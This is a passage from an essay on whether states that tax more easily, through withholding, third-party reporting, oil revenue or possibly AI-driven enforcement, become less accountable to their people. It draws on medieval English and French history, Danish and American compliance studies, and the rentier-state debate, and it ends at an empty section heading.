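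In 1994 the historians Philip Hoffman and Kathryn Norberg edited *Fiscal Crises, Liberty, and Representative Government*, a comparison of European states between 1450 and 1789. They concluded that governments with strong representative institutions, such as England's and the Dutch Republic's, raised more tax than absolute monarchies did. At first sight, this supports the bargaining side. It fits Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people hand over more tax when they have a say in how it is spent. If so, a king gained by sharing power, and easier coercion would have reduced that gain.

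The same pattern would also appear if only strong states could both tax heavily and keep a parliament going.

### Parliament as a duty

Boucoyannis (2015) makes this argument in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, starting with the dates. Historians conventionally date the English Parliament from 1216 and consider it fully formed by 1295, so seventeenth-century quarrels over Stuart finances cannot explain why it existed. The Crown was also already unusually strong by 1216. Henry II had rebuilt the courts and the administration from 1154 onwards, and King John (1199–1216) raised more than six times what a predecessor had raised in thirty years, after inflation.

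In the usual account of Magna Carta, the barons made King John, defeated in France and desperate for money, grant them rights in exchange for taxes in 1215. Boucoyannis argues that they rebelled because he had been taking so much from them for so long. Only two of the charter's 63 articles concerned taxation, and later versions dropped both. The charter contained no request for a parliament. By 1400, Parliament had asked kings forty times to reconfirm the charter when they wanted taxes. On the bargaining account, taxpayers were holding kings to a deal. Boucoyannis thinks kings kept breaking their promise, and taxpayers paid some of the highest taxes per head in Europe to have it renewed.

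People came to Parliament because the king ordered them to. Great nobles received personal summonses, and those who stayed away without the king's written permission faced a penalty. Counties and towns received written orders to send representatives and had to pay their costs, which for a knight could be double his daily wage as a soldier. Few representatives in the early period served more than once. By the early 1400s, outsiders wanted the seats so much that Parliament passed laws to keep them out.

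Kings summoned representatives because a representative could bind the people who sent him. The idea came from Roman law, which let a person appoint an agent with full powers to act in court but required him to accept the result. In his summons of 1295, Edward I demanded that representatives have such powers so that business would not stay unfinished "for defect of this power". Once a county's knights had agreed to a tax, the county could not object when the collector arrived. Choosing representatives took a lot of administrative work, with royal officials probably running about 640 elections between 1313 and 1316.

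In the later book *Kings as Judges* (2021), Boucoyannis adds an explanation of why Parliament met often enough to become an institution. The book's data show that taxes were too irregular to cause this, since kings asked for them mainly in wartime, whereas justice was in constant demand. Parliament was also a court where people brought petitions, and the king made his nobles come and help hear them. Meeting regularly gave the nobles the chance to cooperate against him, so on this account their compulsory service eventually led to limits on royal power.

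### England and France

If hard bargaining produced representation, the French should have had more of it, because they bargained harder. Their representatives were often instructed only to listen and report back, so they could say they had no authority to agree to anything. French assemblies rejected taxes for wars that had not yet started, demanded that collection stop when the fighting did, and sometimes got refunds. In 1355 the national assembly, the Estates-General, agreed to pay for the country's defence only if it could meet regularly and control how the money was collected and spent. The deal collapsed because the nobles did not comply.

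Boucoyannis counts every meeting kings held with nobles or towns up to 1350 and finds that French kings asked for consent more often than English kings did, though they asked separately in dozens of places. The Estates-General did not meet between 1614 and 1789. Provincial assemblies kept negotiating taxes until the Revolution, but France still became an absolute monarchy.

Between 1200 and 1498 the English Crown collected three to four times as much revenue per head as the French, according to the Oxford essay. Boucoyannis attributes the difference mainly to the nobility. The English king could tax his most powerful subjects and make them attend Parliament, which gave them a reason to care about what it did. French and Castilian kings could not, so they had to deal mostly with towns, which were too weak to resist a king on their own. Castile's assembly went on meeting but still represented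 only its cities, leaving out most of the population.

On this view, high taxes and strong parliaments went together because both needed a powerful king, which reverses the usual reading of Hoffman and Norberg's finding. The medieval figures support Boucoyannis on the order of events, since England was already taxing heavily when Parliament was new. But England and France differed in many ways besides their nobles, as she acknowledges, and a comparison of a few kingdoms cannot show which of those differences mattered.

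### Where the compulsion account is weak

Boucoyannis limits her argument to how representative institutions began, and accepts that bargaining could win further rights once Parliament existed. That concession is important for the question about AI, because most of the countries now automating their tax offices already have parliaments. A more powerful tax office might not have prevented England's Parliament from forming, but it might have let Charles I rule without it for longer.

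Koyama, Desiree Desierto and others restore the barons' military strength to the explanation of Magna Carta. A feudal king had no monopoly on force, because his nobles had their own soldiers. Custom also allowed them to withdraw their loyalty if he abused them, and English kings executed no earl for open rebellion between 1076 and 1306. Desierto, Koyama and Jacob Hall collected data on every English baron of the early thirteenth century and found that a baron was more likely to join the revolt against John when rebels in his family network held more castles. The barons needed both a grievance, which John's taxes supplied, and military strength that the king could not easily take from them.

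The barons' leverage came from their castles and their ability to fight, and they would have kept it even if the king had known their exact incomes. If that is typical, historians who stress taxpayers' ability to hide money have been focusing on a minor source of taxpayers' power.

Koyama cites António Henriques and Nuno Palma, who found no clear difference between Spanish and English institutions until the mid-seventeenth century. If medieval kings' power over their nobles had determined how these institutions developed, the two countries should have diverged sooner.

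Weak rulers have sometimes offered representation in exchange for taxes, too. Kienitz (2024), in *Between State and Democracy*, studies the Russian Empire, where landowners had long obstructed the central government. In 1864 the tsar created elected local assemblies, the *zemstvos*, which gave landowners control over local budgets in return for taxing themselves and sharing what they knew about their districts. This comes closer to buying representation than anything in thirteenth-century England. But the landowners gained influence only over local affairs, and the tsar remained an autocrat.

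### The American colonies refuse

The American Revolution is a poor example of a tax bargain, despite its slogan, "No taxation without representation." Britain's Parliament taxed colonists who elected none of its members. Their resistance in the 1760s led it to repeal several taxes, including the stamp tax, a concession consistent with the bargaining account. But Parliament still claimed the right to tax them, and it kept a tax on tea. The tea tax raised little money. It was partly meant to pay colonial officials' salaries, so that officials would be loyal to Britain and depend less on the colonists' assemblies for their pay. The colonists understood that this would reduce their influence.

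The quarrel ended in war, and Britain never gave the Americans representation in return for taxes. Boucoyannis (2013) argues in *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation* that they got it by overthrowing the government and then building on institutions they already had. The colonies had been electing assemblies for generations. Taxes gave Americans a reason to fight and a shared way to express their grievances, but it is hard to conclude more than that from the case.

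### If the king had owned a better tax office

The two accounts differ on what happens when a state gets better at making people pay. On the bargaining account, the state makes smaller concessions, a danger illustrated by Charles I's customs duties. In the formula above, enforcement that stops people hiding wealth lowers *e*, which reduces the concession. People who can still move their wealth elsewhere keep some of their influence, while everyone else loses most of theirs.

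On the compulsion account, demands for representation grow, because people who have to pay, and know that they will have to pay again, have more reason to want a say in what the government does. Boucoyannis adds the condition that the powerful must pay as well. A tax office that used AI to find every waiter's undeclared tip but left the richest families' offshore companies alone would be more like the French monarchy than the English one, and the people best able to resist the government would have no reason to do so.

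Taxpayers who demanded a say also did not always get one. King John taxed his barons relentlessly for about fifteen years before Magna Carta, and he gave in only after his allies had lost the battle of Bouvines in 1214 and the barons had taken up arms.

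## The twentieth century: tax taken through employers and banks

Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years partly because his officers could collect customs duties at the ports, where goods were easy to see. Twentieth-century governments similarly collected tax on wages through employers' payrolls. Decades ago, rich democracies therefore largely stopped relying on workers to report their pay honestly. Their parliaments kept meeting and citizens kept the vote, so anything citizens may have lost was less obvious.

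### Collecting at the payroll

Before 1943, Americans who owed income tax calculated and paid it the following year, often after they had spent the income. This was manageable while few people earned enough to owe anything. During the Second World War, Congress extended the income tax to ordinary workers, and the tax office could not collect lump sums from tens of millions of them.

Governments already had a remedy in withholding. Britain had used a crude form of it in the early nineteenth century, and American employers had deducted Social Security contributions from wages since 1937. Congress extended withholding to the income tax in 1943, and Britain introduced its own system, Pay As You Earn, in 1944.

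Each payday, the employer looks up how much tax is due on the worker's wage, sends that amount to the government and pays the worker the rest. Third-party reporting lets the tax office check the tax. An American employer files a form stating what it paid each worker over the year, and the worker gets a copy to use for their tax return. If the two don't match, the tax office looks into it. Banks report interest in the same way but usually don't withhold tax. In Denmark, the tax office fills in the return with these figures and sends it to the taxpayer to check.

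Withholding also shifts the burden of pursuing money from the government to the taxpayer. An American worker whose employer has deducted too much must file a return to get the excess back, so people often file to claim a refund rather than to pay. Bishop-Henchman of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, notes that in a year when the federal income tax on individuals raised $1.1 trillion, the Treasury had $787 billion of it before the April filing deadline.

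### Why large employers rarely cheat with their staff

Withholding works only if the employer reports wages honestly. An employer and a worker could agree to report half the worker's pay and split the tax they saved. Such deals are rare in large firms, even though rich countries audit few people and impose modest fines. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) argue that this is because a large firm needs accurate books to run its business, many of its employees see those books, and any one of them can reveal the fraud.

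In their model, a firm has *N* employees, who all know both the true wages and the falsely reported ones. Each has a small probability ε of revealing the truth, out of anger at the boss, out of guilt or by mistake. The government detects cheating only when someone reveals it, but a single disclosure leads to an audit that uncovers everything. The cheats then owe the evaded tax plus a fine equal to a fraction θ of that tax.

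The chance that nobody talks is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Hiding a dollar of tax saves a dollar, and on average it costs:

[1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ] × (1 + θ)

Cheating pays as long as this is less than 1. Setting it equal to 1 gives the size at which a firm should stop:

*N* = log[θ ÷ (1 + θ)] ÷ log(1 − ε)

Suppose that each employee has a 1 per cent chance of talking and the fine is 20 per cent of the hidden tax. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the risk of being caught rises with the number of employees.

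| Employees | Chance that somebody talks | Average cost of hiding $1 of tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $0.11 |
| 50 | 39% | $0.47 |
| 178 | 83% | $1.00 |
| 500 | 99% | $1.19 |

A family restaurant with ten staff would cheat but a factory with 500 would not, although both face the same law and the same small fine. The formula does not include the tax rate, so in this version of the model a government can raise the rate without tempting the factory to cheat.

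In the standard model of evasion, the probability of detection depends on the tax office, but when tax is taken through employers it depends on their staff. The state needs only one informer in a large workforce instead of honest reports from everyone, and the employer keeps most of the necessary evidence for its own reasons. Some governments pay informers. The United States gives them 15 to 30 per cent of the tax recovered in cases above $2 million.

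Kleven and colleagues also consider a firm in which each worker knows only their own pay. Only workers whose wages the firm has hidden can then expose it, so it can safely hide the wages of a limited number, and it gains most by choosing the highest paid. As the firm grows, the share of wages it can hide shrinks towards zero. This fits the behaviour of large companies, which report ordinary wages accurately and, when they evade, tend to use tax shelters that only a few accountants understand.

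The model may make enforcement look easier than it is, because it assumes that each worker decides independently whether to talk, whereas workers who all fear dismissal may all keep quiet. Kleven and colleagues accept that fear of losing a job would make enforcement harder, but argue that it would not change the main result.

### What auditors found

A Danish experiment is the best test of whether people comply because they are honest or because they have no choice. In the experiment, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), the tax authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half, and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to people chosen at random from both groups.

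The auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported, but an evasion rate of around 40 per cent on income that only the taxpayer reported. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most Danish income. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because people already declared almost all of it.

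Danes were less honest about income that nobody else reported. This suggests that willingness was not the main reason they paid, despite their reputation for trusting their government and paying high taxes willingly. The experiment counts against the view that modern governments depend on goodwill to tax wages. It is weaker evidence on whether Danes would vote for high taxes without that trust.

American figures show the same pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives the share of each kind of income that people misreport.

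| How the income reaches the taxpayer | Example | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| The payer reports it and withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| The payer reports it but withholds no tax | Bank interest | 6% |
| Little or no reporting by anyone else | Profits of a one-person business | 55% |

These rates come from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumed that people's behaviour had not changed since. It also raised the rates to account for evasion that its auditors probably missed, so they are not directly comparable with the Danish ones. They are still the latest available because the IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025, as Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

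Reporting accounts for most of the drop from 55 per cent to 1 per cent, and withholding accounts for the last few points. The comparison is not controlled, since people who want to hide income may choose to work for themselves. But the gap is so large that self-selection is unlikely to explain most of it.

### More revenue, and the question of why

The American states adopted withholding for their own income taxes at different times between 1948 and 1987. *The effects of introducing withholding and third-party reporting on tax collections* (Bagchi and Dušek, 2021) compared states that had just adopted it with states that had not, and found that withholding raised income tax revenue by about 29 per cent, immediately and permanently, without any change in tax rates. If better compliance explains the whole increase, more than a fifth of the tax collected under withholding had previously gone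 uncollected. Some of the gain seems to have come from people who had not been filing returns.

A smaller reform in Pennsylvania had a smaller effect. In 2012 the state required all employers to withhold local income tax, and Bagchi (2025), in *The Effects of Introducing Withholding on Tax Compliance*, found that collections rose by about 9 per cent. They rose more where fewer residents had been subject to withholding before. The same law also merged the many local collectors into one per county, so withholding may not account for the whole increase.

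Whether easier collection leads governments to tax more is harder to establish. Bagchi and Dušek (2023), in *Tax Withholding and the Size of Government*, found that states came to rely more heavily on income tax after adopting withholding. But the states also raised their tax rates as they adopted it, which suggests that many introduced withholding because they had already decided to spend more. Dušek (2006), an earlier version of this research, found that revenue from other taxes rose at the same time. This supports the same interpretation, because withholding cannot have made a sales tax easier to collect.

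The longer record is similarly ambiguous. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez collected figures for 14 rich countries over a century or more. Governments typically took less than 10 per cent of national income in tax until about a hundred years ago, and now take between 35 and 50 per cent. Almost all of the growth came from taxes that can draw on third-party information, such as income tax, social security contributions and value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that each business in a supply chain pays on the value it adds. The two world wars explain the timing in Britain and, partly, in the United States, but the rise was just as large and much smoother in neutral Sweden.

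In the twentieth century, these governments learned to tax wages without workers' cooperation, and they also began to provide most of their people with pensions, schools and, in many countries, health care. A ruler who no longer needed to please taxpayers would have had little reason to provide these things. One explanation is that voters demanded them, and another is that large firms made it possible to pay for them. Either way, governments kept giving people something in return for their taxes after collection became easier.

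### Taxes that people stop noticing

Withholding may still have made it easier to raise taxes without public debate. Critics often make this claim, and Bishop-Henchman cites the US Treasury's own view that withholding made the tax less transparent. Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, would abolish withholding, arguing that people who pay their own taxes watch more closely how the government spends the money. Wage withholding is a poor test of this idea because it also reduces evasion, so a rise in revenue could come from either effect. Road tolls are a better test. Toll booths with barriers already collected from every driver, so automation mainly changed how much drivers noticed paying.

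American toll roads introduced electronic collection over several decades. With a small device on the windscreen, drivers pay from an account without stopping. The economist Amy Finkelstein suspected that drivers who no longer handed over coins would lose track of the price. In 2007 she surveyed 214 people at an antiques show in Massachusetts, many of whom had driven there on a toll road. Drivers who paid electronically were much less likely to know what they had paid.

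In *E-ZTax*, Finkelstein then compared tolls before and after the change. She found that once electronic payment was established, tolls were 20 to 40 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. Drivers also responded less to toll increases, which in the bargaining model means that the tax base had become less elastic. Finkelstein judged that several other explanations probably could not account for the rise.

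When drivers paid by hand, officials tended to avoid raising tolls in election years, presumably because they feared voters would punish them. After automation, the timing of elections had less influence on tolls. Although voters had the same power to remove politicians, politicians had less reason to fear they would use it over a toll.

Property tax is a second case in which the method of payment changed while the tax stayed much the same. American homeowners usually get a large bill once or twice a year, which makes it one of the most noticeable taxes. Many people with mortgages instead pay through escrow, where the lender adds a share of the tax to each monthly payment, holds the money and pays the local government. In *The Hated Property Tax*, Cabral and Hoxby (2012) asked whether taxes were higher where more homeowners paid this way.

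Places where escrow is common may also differ in other ways, so Cabral and Hoxby used differences in escrow that came from the banks. Some national banking groups had large businesses collecting mortgage payments, and towns where those groups happened to operate had more escrow. The national size of a group's collection business should have little to do with one town's politics. Where escrow was more common, property taxes were higher and tax revolts less likely. People were also less aware of what they paid, according to a summary of the work on Econlib, an economics website.

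Escrow has not ended property tax revolts, though. The magazine City Journal describes a growing wave of them, with more than a dozen states debating reforms after rising home values pushed up bills. People who barely notice a tax can start to notice it again if it rises enough.

### When people protest

The evidence on tolls and property tax doesn't show how withholding affects organised resistance. In *Do Visible Taxes Cause Protest*, Martin and Gabay (2007) searched the *New York Times* and an archive of world news and found 67 protests against taxes in 16 rich democracies between 1966 and 2000.

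People often mean one of two things when they call a tax visible. A tax is *salient* if people can easily tell how much it costs them, and *traceable* if they can easily tell that politicians are responsible for the cost. A wage slip can make an income tax more salient, because it lists the deduction every month. But deducting the tax from wages makes it less traceable, because the employer takes the money before the worker receives it.

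About half the protests were against taxes on goods and services, which scholars had often described as nearly invisible. Income taxes accounted for 30 per cent, and payroll taxes for none. The size of the tax was the best predictor of protest, but withholding also mattered. For a heavy income tax that the tax office calculated, Martin and Gabay estimated the chance of a reported protest in a given year at 36 per cent if people paid it themselves and 11 per cent if employers withheld it. Features that should have affected only how noticeable a tax was, such as whether shops included it in their prices, made no clear difference.

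These estimates rest on few events and on what foreign news editors chose to print. Martin and Gabay left Italy out of their main analysis because it had an outsized influence on the results. They ran several checks for bias in the news coverage, and the findings mostly held up.

They also seem to disagree with the toll and property tax studies about why payment methods matter, since those studies emphasise people's awareness of the cost. But this may be partly because the studies measured different things. A driver who does not know what a toll costs may keep driving and forget about it at the next election, without ever considering a protest. Automatic payment also hides both the amount and the politician who set it, so neither the toll study nor the property tax study can show which effect was larger.

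### How far the precedent reaches

Tax collection through employers removed much of the need for wage earners to cooperate, but elected governments remained accountable in every ordinary sense. People could still vote, march and stop work. Britain had withheld tax from wages for 46 years when Margaret Thatcher's government extended the poll tax, a flat charge on each adult, to England and Wales in 1990. The riots and refusals to pay that followed helped to bring her down. In Denmark, where the tax office already knew almost everyone's wages, a proposed VAT increase provoked a strike by 200,000 people in 1974.

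That is strong evidence against the idea that accountability collapses once a state can tax people without relying on their honesty. Accountability appears to have weakened in narrower ways: particular taxes became easier to raise, politicians became less wary of raising them before elections, and workers became less likely to protest. These effects depended on how noticeable payment was, not on how well the state caught cheats. An AI system that chooses which returns to audit would leave the tax as noticeable as before, and people who get an audit letter may notice it more. AI that calculated each person's tax and took it from their bank account, with no return to file, would be much more like the electronic toll.

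This evidence comes from countries that already had elections, independent courts and a free press when withholding arrived, so it fits Stasavage's argument that institutions of consent can survive a strong bureaucracy if they come first. It cannot show what would happen in a country without them. Germany, an intermediate case, began withholding income tax from wages in 1920, when its democracy was new, and became a dictatorship in 1933. Few historians would count withholding among the causes, but the German case shows that the good record of Britain and the United States was not guaranteed.

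The wartime governments that introduced withholding also needed their citizens to serve as soldiers, work in factories and accept rationing, which gave those citizens leverage unrelated to their tax returns.

The system also depended on employers' cooperation. They did the calculations and bore the cost, and if most of them had stopped cooperating, the government would have had to go back to collecting from each worker. Businesses that collect taxes for the state have sometimes organised to oppose taxes. Martin and Gabay describe how shopkeepers in Copenhagen, who had to collect the sales tax, formed an association in 1965 to press for tax cuts and had their own political party by 1967. French shopkeepers held at least seven protests against social security taxes in 1969, some of them violent. If AI let a tax office read payments directly from bank records, employers and shopkeepers would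 have less power to resist, though banks would have more.

Withholding also left out the people who are now the most obvious targets for AI. Unpaid tax on income that nobody else reports, such as the profits of small businesses, farms and landlords, accounts for $179 billion of the $696 billion in tax that the IRS estimates Americans failed to pay voluntarily and on time for 2022. People with this kind of income could still hide it during eighty years of withholding, so the experience of wage earners is only a rough guide to how they would react to losing that ability.

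## Oil states since 1970: governments that do not need taxes

Withholding took tax out of workers' pay before they could hide it, but the workers still paid. In the 1970s, several governments around the Persian Gulf came to hardly need their citizens' money. They sold oil abroad and used the proceeds to run the state and give citizens jobs, schooling and medical care. If governments become accountable because they need taxpayers, these should be among the least accountable in the world. Most of them are monarchies where citizens cannot vote the ruler out, which fits the theory, but political scientists have argued for half a century about whether oil money is the reason.

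### The rentier state

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy set out the idea of the rentier state in a 1970 essay about Iran. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he defined such a state by the payments it receives directly from foreign people, companies or governments. Oil was the obvious example, because pumping it had little connection to the rest of the economy. Mahdavy observed that a government with this income can grow without taxing its citizens, which makes it independent of them and leaves it money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

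In 1987 the economists Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in an edited book, *The Rentier State*. They and others described states that mainly handed out money rather than collecting it, and reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation." Moore's *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance* traces the proposed link between broad taxes and limits on government to Schumpeter.

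The theory has three mechanisms. Under the *tax mechanism*, people who pay no taxes have less reason to ask what the government does with its money, and the government has no reason to bargain with them. Under the *spending mechanism*, the government buys support with public jobs and subsidies. Under the *repression mechanism*, the government spends its money on police, soldiers and informers.

Theorists disagree about how oil wealth affects welfare spending. According to *From Rents to Welfare*, writers in the rentier state tradition expect oil-rich rulers to pacify the whole population with generous welfare. Others expect rulers to neglect the population, because a small elite that lives off oil does not need a healthy or educated workforce.

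Unlike the tax mechanism, the other two work through spending on patronage and police, which a government can also fund by collecting more tax from its people.

### Kuwait's merchants

Kuwait's history before oil fits the bargaining account closely. The ruling Al Sabah family had little income of its own and relied on merchants who owned the pearling and trading fleets. Around 1910 the ruler, Mubarak, raised their taxes to pay for his wars, and several leading pearl merchants left, most of them for Bahrain. Mubarak dropped the taxes and persuaded them to come back. As in Bates and Lien's model, he gave way because the merchants could move their wealth out of his reach.

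In 1938 Kuwait's leading merchant families elected a legislative council, which took charge of the country's finances. A foreign oil company was already paying the ruler for the right to drill. When the council demanded that he hand over the company's next cheque, he dissolved it. Oil exports began in 1946, and the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes what followed as a trade in which the merchants gave up their claim to a share in government and received a large share of the new wealth.

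Kuwait does not fit the theory perfectly, because its 1962 constitution created an elected National Assembly that could question ministers and force them out. The assembly became the most assertive parliament in the Gulf, though its voters paid no income tax. One likely reason for its creation is that Iraq had claimed Kuwait as its own territory in 1961, so the ruler needed his people's loyalty even though he did not need their money. But the assembly's powers were not secure. Emirs suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and in May 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

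Michael Herb, a political scientist who studies the Gulf, argues that oil income affects politics through several channels, which can work in opposite directions. He thinks careful case studies capture this better than large statistical models do, but most of the debate has relied on statistics.

### Taxes and what people get for them

The American political scientist Michael Ross started much of that debate. His 2004 article, *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test two versions of the claim.

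One version is that the larger the share of national income a government takes, the more its people should demand a say. The other is that this demand should depend on how much people pay relative to the services they get. Suppose two autocrats each raise taxes from 15 to 20 per cent of national income, and one spends the extra money on clinics while the other spends it on palaces. Both should face the same pressure to share power under the first version, but the palace-builder should face more under the second.

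Ross found that countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to government services, while a heavier tax burden made no clear difference by itself. This fits Levi's view that people pay willingly when they think they get value for money. It also suggests a problem with the argument that better tax collection makes governments less accountable. If a better tax office brings in more money and services stay the same, people get less for their taxes and should press harder for a say in government.

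The evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests, because Ross had to rely on international revenue data with many gaps. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) built a new dataset for *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* because they judged that such data undermined the early studies of government revenue.

### Finding the right comparison

Most researchers left out taxes and tested whether countries that depend more on oil are less democratic. In an influential 2001 study of the same 113 countries, Ross found that those with higher oil exports as a share of national income scored lower on Polity, a measure of democracy. Polity scores run from −10 for a full autocracy to +10 for a full democracy and are based partly on how a country chooses its leaders and what limits those leaders face.

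Richer countries also tend to be more democratic, so studies like this hold income constant. Herb objected in 2005 that this treats oil states unfairly. A hypothetical country might have an income of $30,000 a head, $25,000 of it from oil. A model that holds income constant compares it with rich industrial democracies, which makes it look strikingly autocratic. Without the oil, its income would be $5,000 a head, and many countries that poor are autocracies too. Prichard and colleagues report that the link between oil and weaker accountability disappeared when Herb left oil out of the income figures.

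In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised a more serious challenge. Norway and Saudi Arabia differ in religion, history and neighbours as well as in politics, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of oil. Statisticians address this with *country fixed effects*, which give each country its own baseline, and then test whether a country became less democratic than usual when its oil income rose. This removes the influence of any characteristic of a country that never changes.

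Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and looked first at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy fell in 8 of them, rose in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. They then ran a regression on 163 countries, with fixed effects and other controls, and found that more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The big oil change*, using the same data, that the 53 country histories had no comparison group. Many countries without oil became much more democratic after the 1970s. If an oil state's score rose by 10 points in those years while similar countries gained 35, oil may have held it back, but a graph of that state alone would show only an improvement.

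This objection does not apply to the 163-country regression, which included countries without oil. Andersen and Ross criticised that regression for treating oil's role as the same throughout two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 of oil a head in 2007 dollars. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on them. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

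The rentier theory is about money in the government's hands, so it should apply only after this change, and the data fit that prediction. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. They did so five times as often if the threshold for an oil producer is $500 a head instead of $100.

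When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change in 1980, Haber and Menaldo's own regression showed a curse after that date. Its size depended on the details:

| Change in oil's effect dated to | Five-year change in Polity score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for $2,618 more oil income a head |
|---|---|
| 1980 | −1.0 |
| 1984 | −4.7 |

These figures come from a version of the model that Andersen and Ross preferred to Haber and Menaldo's version. Even the larger effect is just under one point on the usual Polity scale. Andersen and Ross think their model understates the effect because it averages autocracies, where oil matters, with democracies, where other studies find no average effect.

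They chose the date of the break partly by looking at where the lines on a graph diverged, which is weaker than predicting it in advance. They also had no reliable country-by-country data on nationalisation and say they cannot prove it was the cause. But the history of the oil industry gives an independent reason to expect a change in those years, and the result holds for any break from 1982 to 1990.

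Ranjit Lall, another political scientist, found further support for the reply after accounting for missing data. Autocracies publish fewer statistics, so dropping every country-year with a gap leaves a sample with too many democracies. Lall filled the gaps with statistical estimates and, like Andersen and Ross, found that oil had a negative effect on democracy after the nationalisations.

### What causes what, and how to measure oil

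Politics can also affect oil income. Andersen and Ross point out that rich democracies invest much more in extraction than other countries do, so democracy may lead to more oil production, which would hide any harm oil does to democracy. Measuring oil as a share of national income can exaggerate that harm. Suppose two countries each produce $1,000 of oil per person, but the rest of the economy brings in $1,000 per person in one and $19,000 in the other. Oil makes up half of the poor country's income and a twentieth of the rich one's. If poor countries are less democratic for reasons unrelated to oil, countries with a higher oil share will tend to be less democratic even if oil has no effect. An autocrat who ruins the country's farms and factories also raises oil's share of income.

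Most researchers now prefer to measure oil income per head because it does not depend on the rest of the economy. In 2011, Kristopher Ramsay estimated the effect of oil income on democracy using natural disasters in other producing regions, which raise the world price for reasons unrelated to a country's own politics. He found that oil income reduces democracy, and Lall's reanalysis supported this finding.

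But oil income per head does not fit the theory exactly either, because oil money matters politically only if the government receives it. Prichard and colleagues instead calculated how much of the revenue each government collected came from ordinary taxes, meaning taxes other than those on natural resources. The rest of the revenue is mostly from oil and minerals.

They ran several kinds of statistical model because each has known weaknesses. Governments that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic in every model, and the relationship was statistically significant in most. When they examined tax and non-tax revenue separately, higher non-tax revenue consistently went with less democracy, and countries that got most of their money that way were much less likely to be democracies. Higher taxes sometimes went with more democracy and sometimes showed no clear relationship with it.

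Their figures therefore support the idea that money from outside helps rulers do without consent. They give much less support to the idea that taxing people makes rulers accountable, which the collection argument relies on. Prichard and colleagues think the effect of taxes is harder to detect because it works through a more complicated process. That is plausible, since the French and English cases showed that whether taxpayers can turn a grievance into bargaining power depends on their circumstances.

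Oil money may weaken accountability more by funding patronage and repression than by reducing taxes. *The "Resource Curse"* (Clase, 2026) reports that for every 1 per cent of national income a country earns from resources, its tax revenue is lower by about 0.2 per cent of national income. A country that earns 10 per cent of its national income from oil would therefore collect less tax, by about 2 per cent of national income. If the government keeps a large part of the oil money, it gains more than it loses in tax and can spend the difference on patronage and police.

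### A new tax in 143 countries

Kato and Tanaka (2019), in *Does taxation lose its role in contemporary democratisation*, studied the opposite case, in which governments began to tax people more effectively. They followed 143 developing countries from 1960 to 2007, many of which adopted VAT on the advice of the International Monetary Fund and foreign experts. Autocracies often introduced the tax before they had elections, without bargaining with the public over it.

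The table shows how strongly VAT was associated with democracy. A positive number means democracy was more likely, and standard errors are in brackets. The fixed-effects column uses only changes within countries, while the other column also uses differences between them.

| Measure of VAT | Fixed effects | Comparison between countries too |
|---|---|---|
| The country has introduced it | 1.13 (0.50) | 1.49 (0.39) |
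| Years since then (logarithm) | 0.84 (0.26) | 0.84 (0.19) |
| Revenue from consumption taxes, as a share of national income | 0.12 (0.18) | 0.16 (0.06) |

A coefficient of 1.13 is a large effect that roughly triples the odds of democracy. It would raise a country's chance of being a democracy from one in five to more than two in five. Adding income tax or total tax revenue to the models did not change the results for VAT, and neither had a clear effect of its own. Like Ross's finding, this suggests that the size of the tax burden is not what matters.

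Kato and Tanaka think that VAT makes democracy more likely by making people angry. It raises prices for everyone, including the poorest, and burdens small businesses with paperwork, while autocrats often provide little in return. Ghana introduced a 17 per cent VAT in 1995. Demonstrations and riots followed within two months, including one in the capital, Accra, in which several people died and about 40 were injured. The government withdrew the tax, then brought it back in 1998 after making it easier to file and offering people compensation. In 2000 Ghana had a peaceful change of power. Across all the countries studied, riots made democracy more likely only where there was a VAT. Kato and Tanaka also argue that a flat tax redistributes little from rich to poor, so the rich have less to fear from giving everyone the vote.

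These results show a correlation between VAT and democracy, which spread across the world in the same decades. Lenders and donors who recommended VAT may also have pressed for elections. Kato and Tanaka found the same pattern after they dropped Eastern Europe, where the fall of communism brought both, and after they controlled for openness to trade, but neither check rules out pressure from donors. The weak result for revenue also fits poorly with the idea that the cost of the tax drives people to protest, since a heavier VAT should then have a larger effect. But that test had only 240 observations with fixed effects, compared with 945 for the other two.

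Even with these doubts, the study is a closer parallel to automated enforcement than anything about oil. Governments designed VAT to be hard to dodge, with each business's records helping the tax office check another's. Rulers imposed it without consent, and countries that had it became more democratic on average.

### How far the curse reaches

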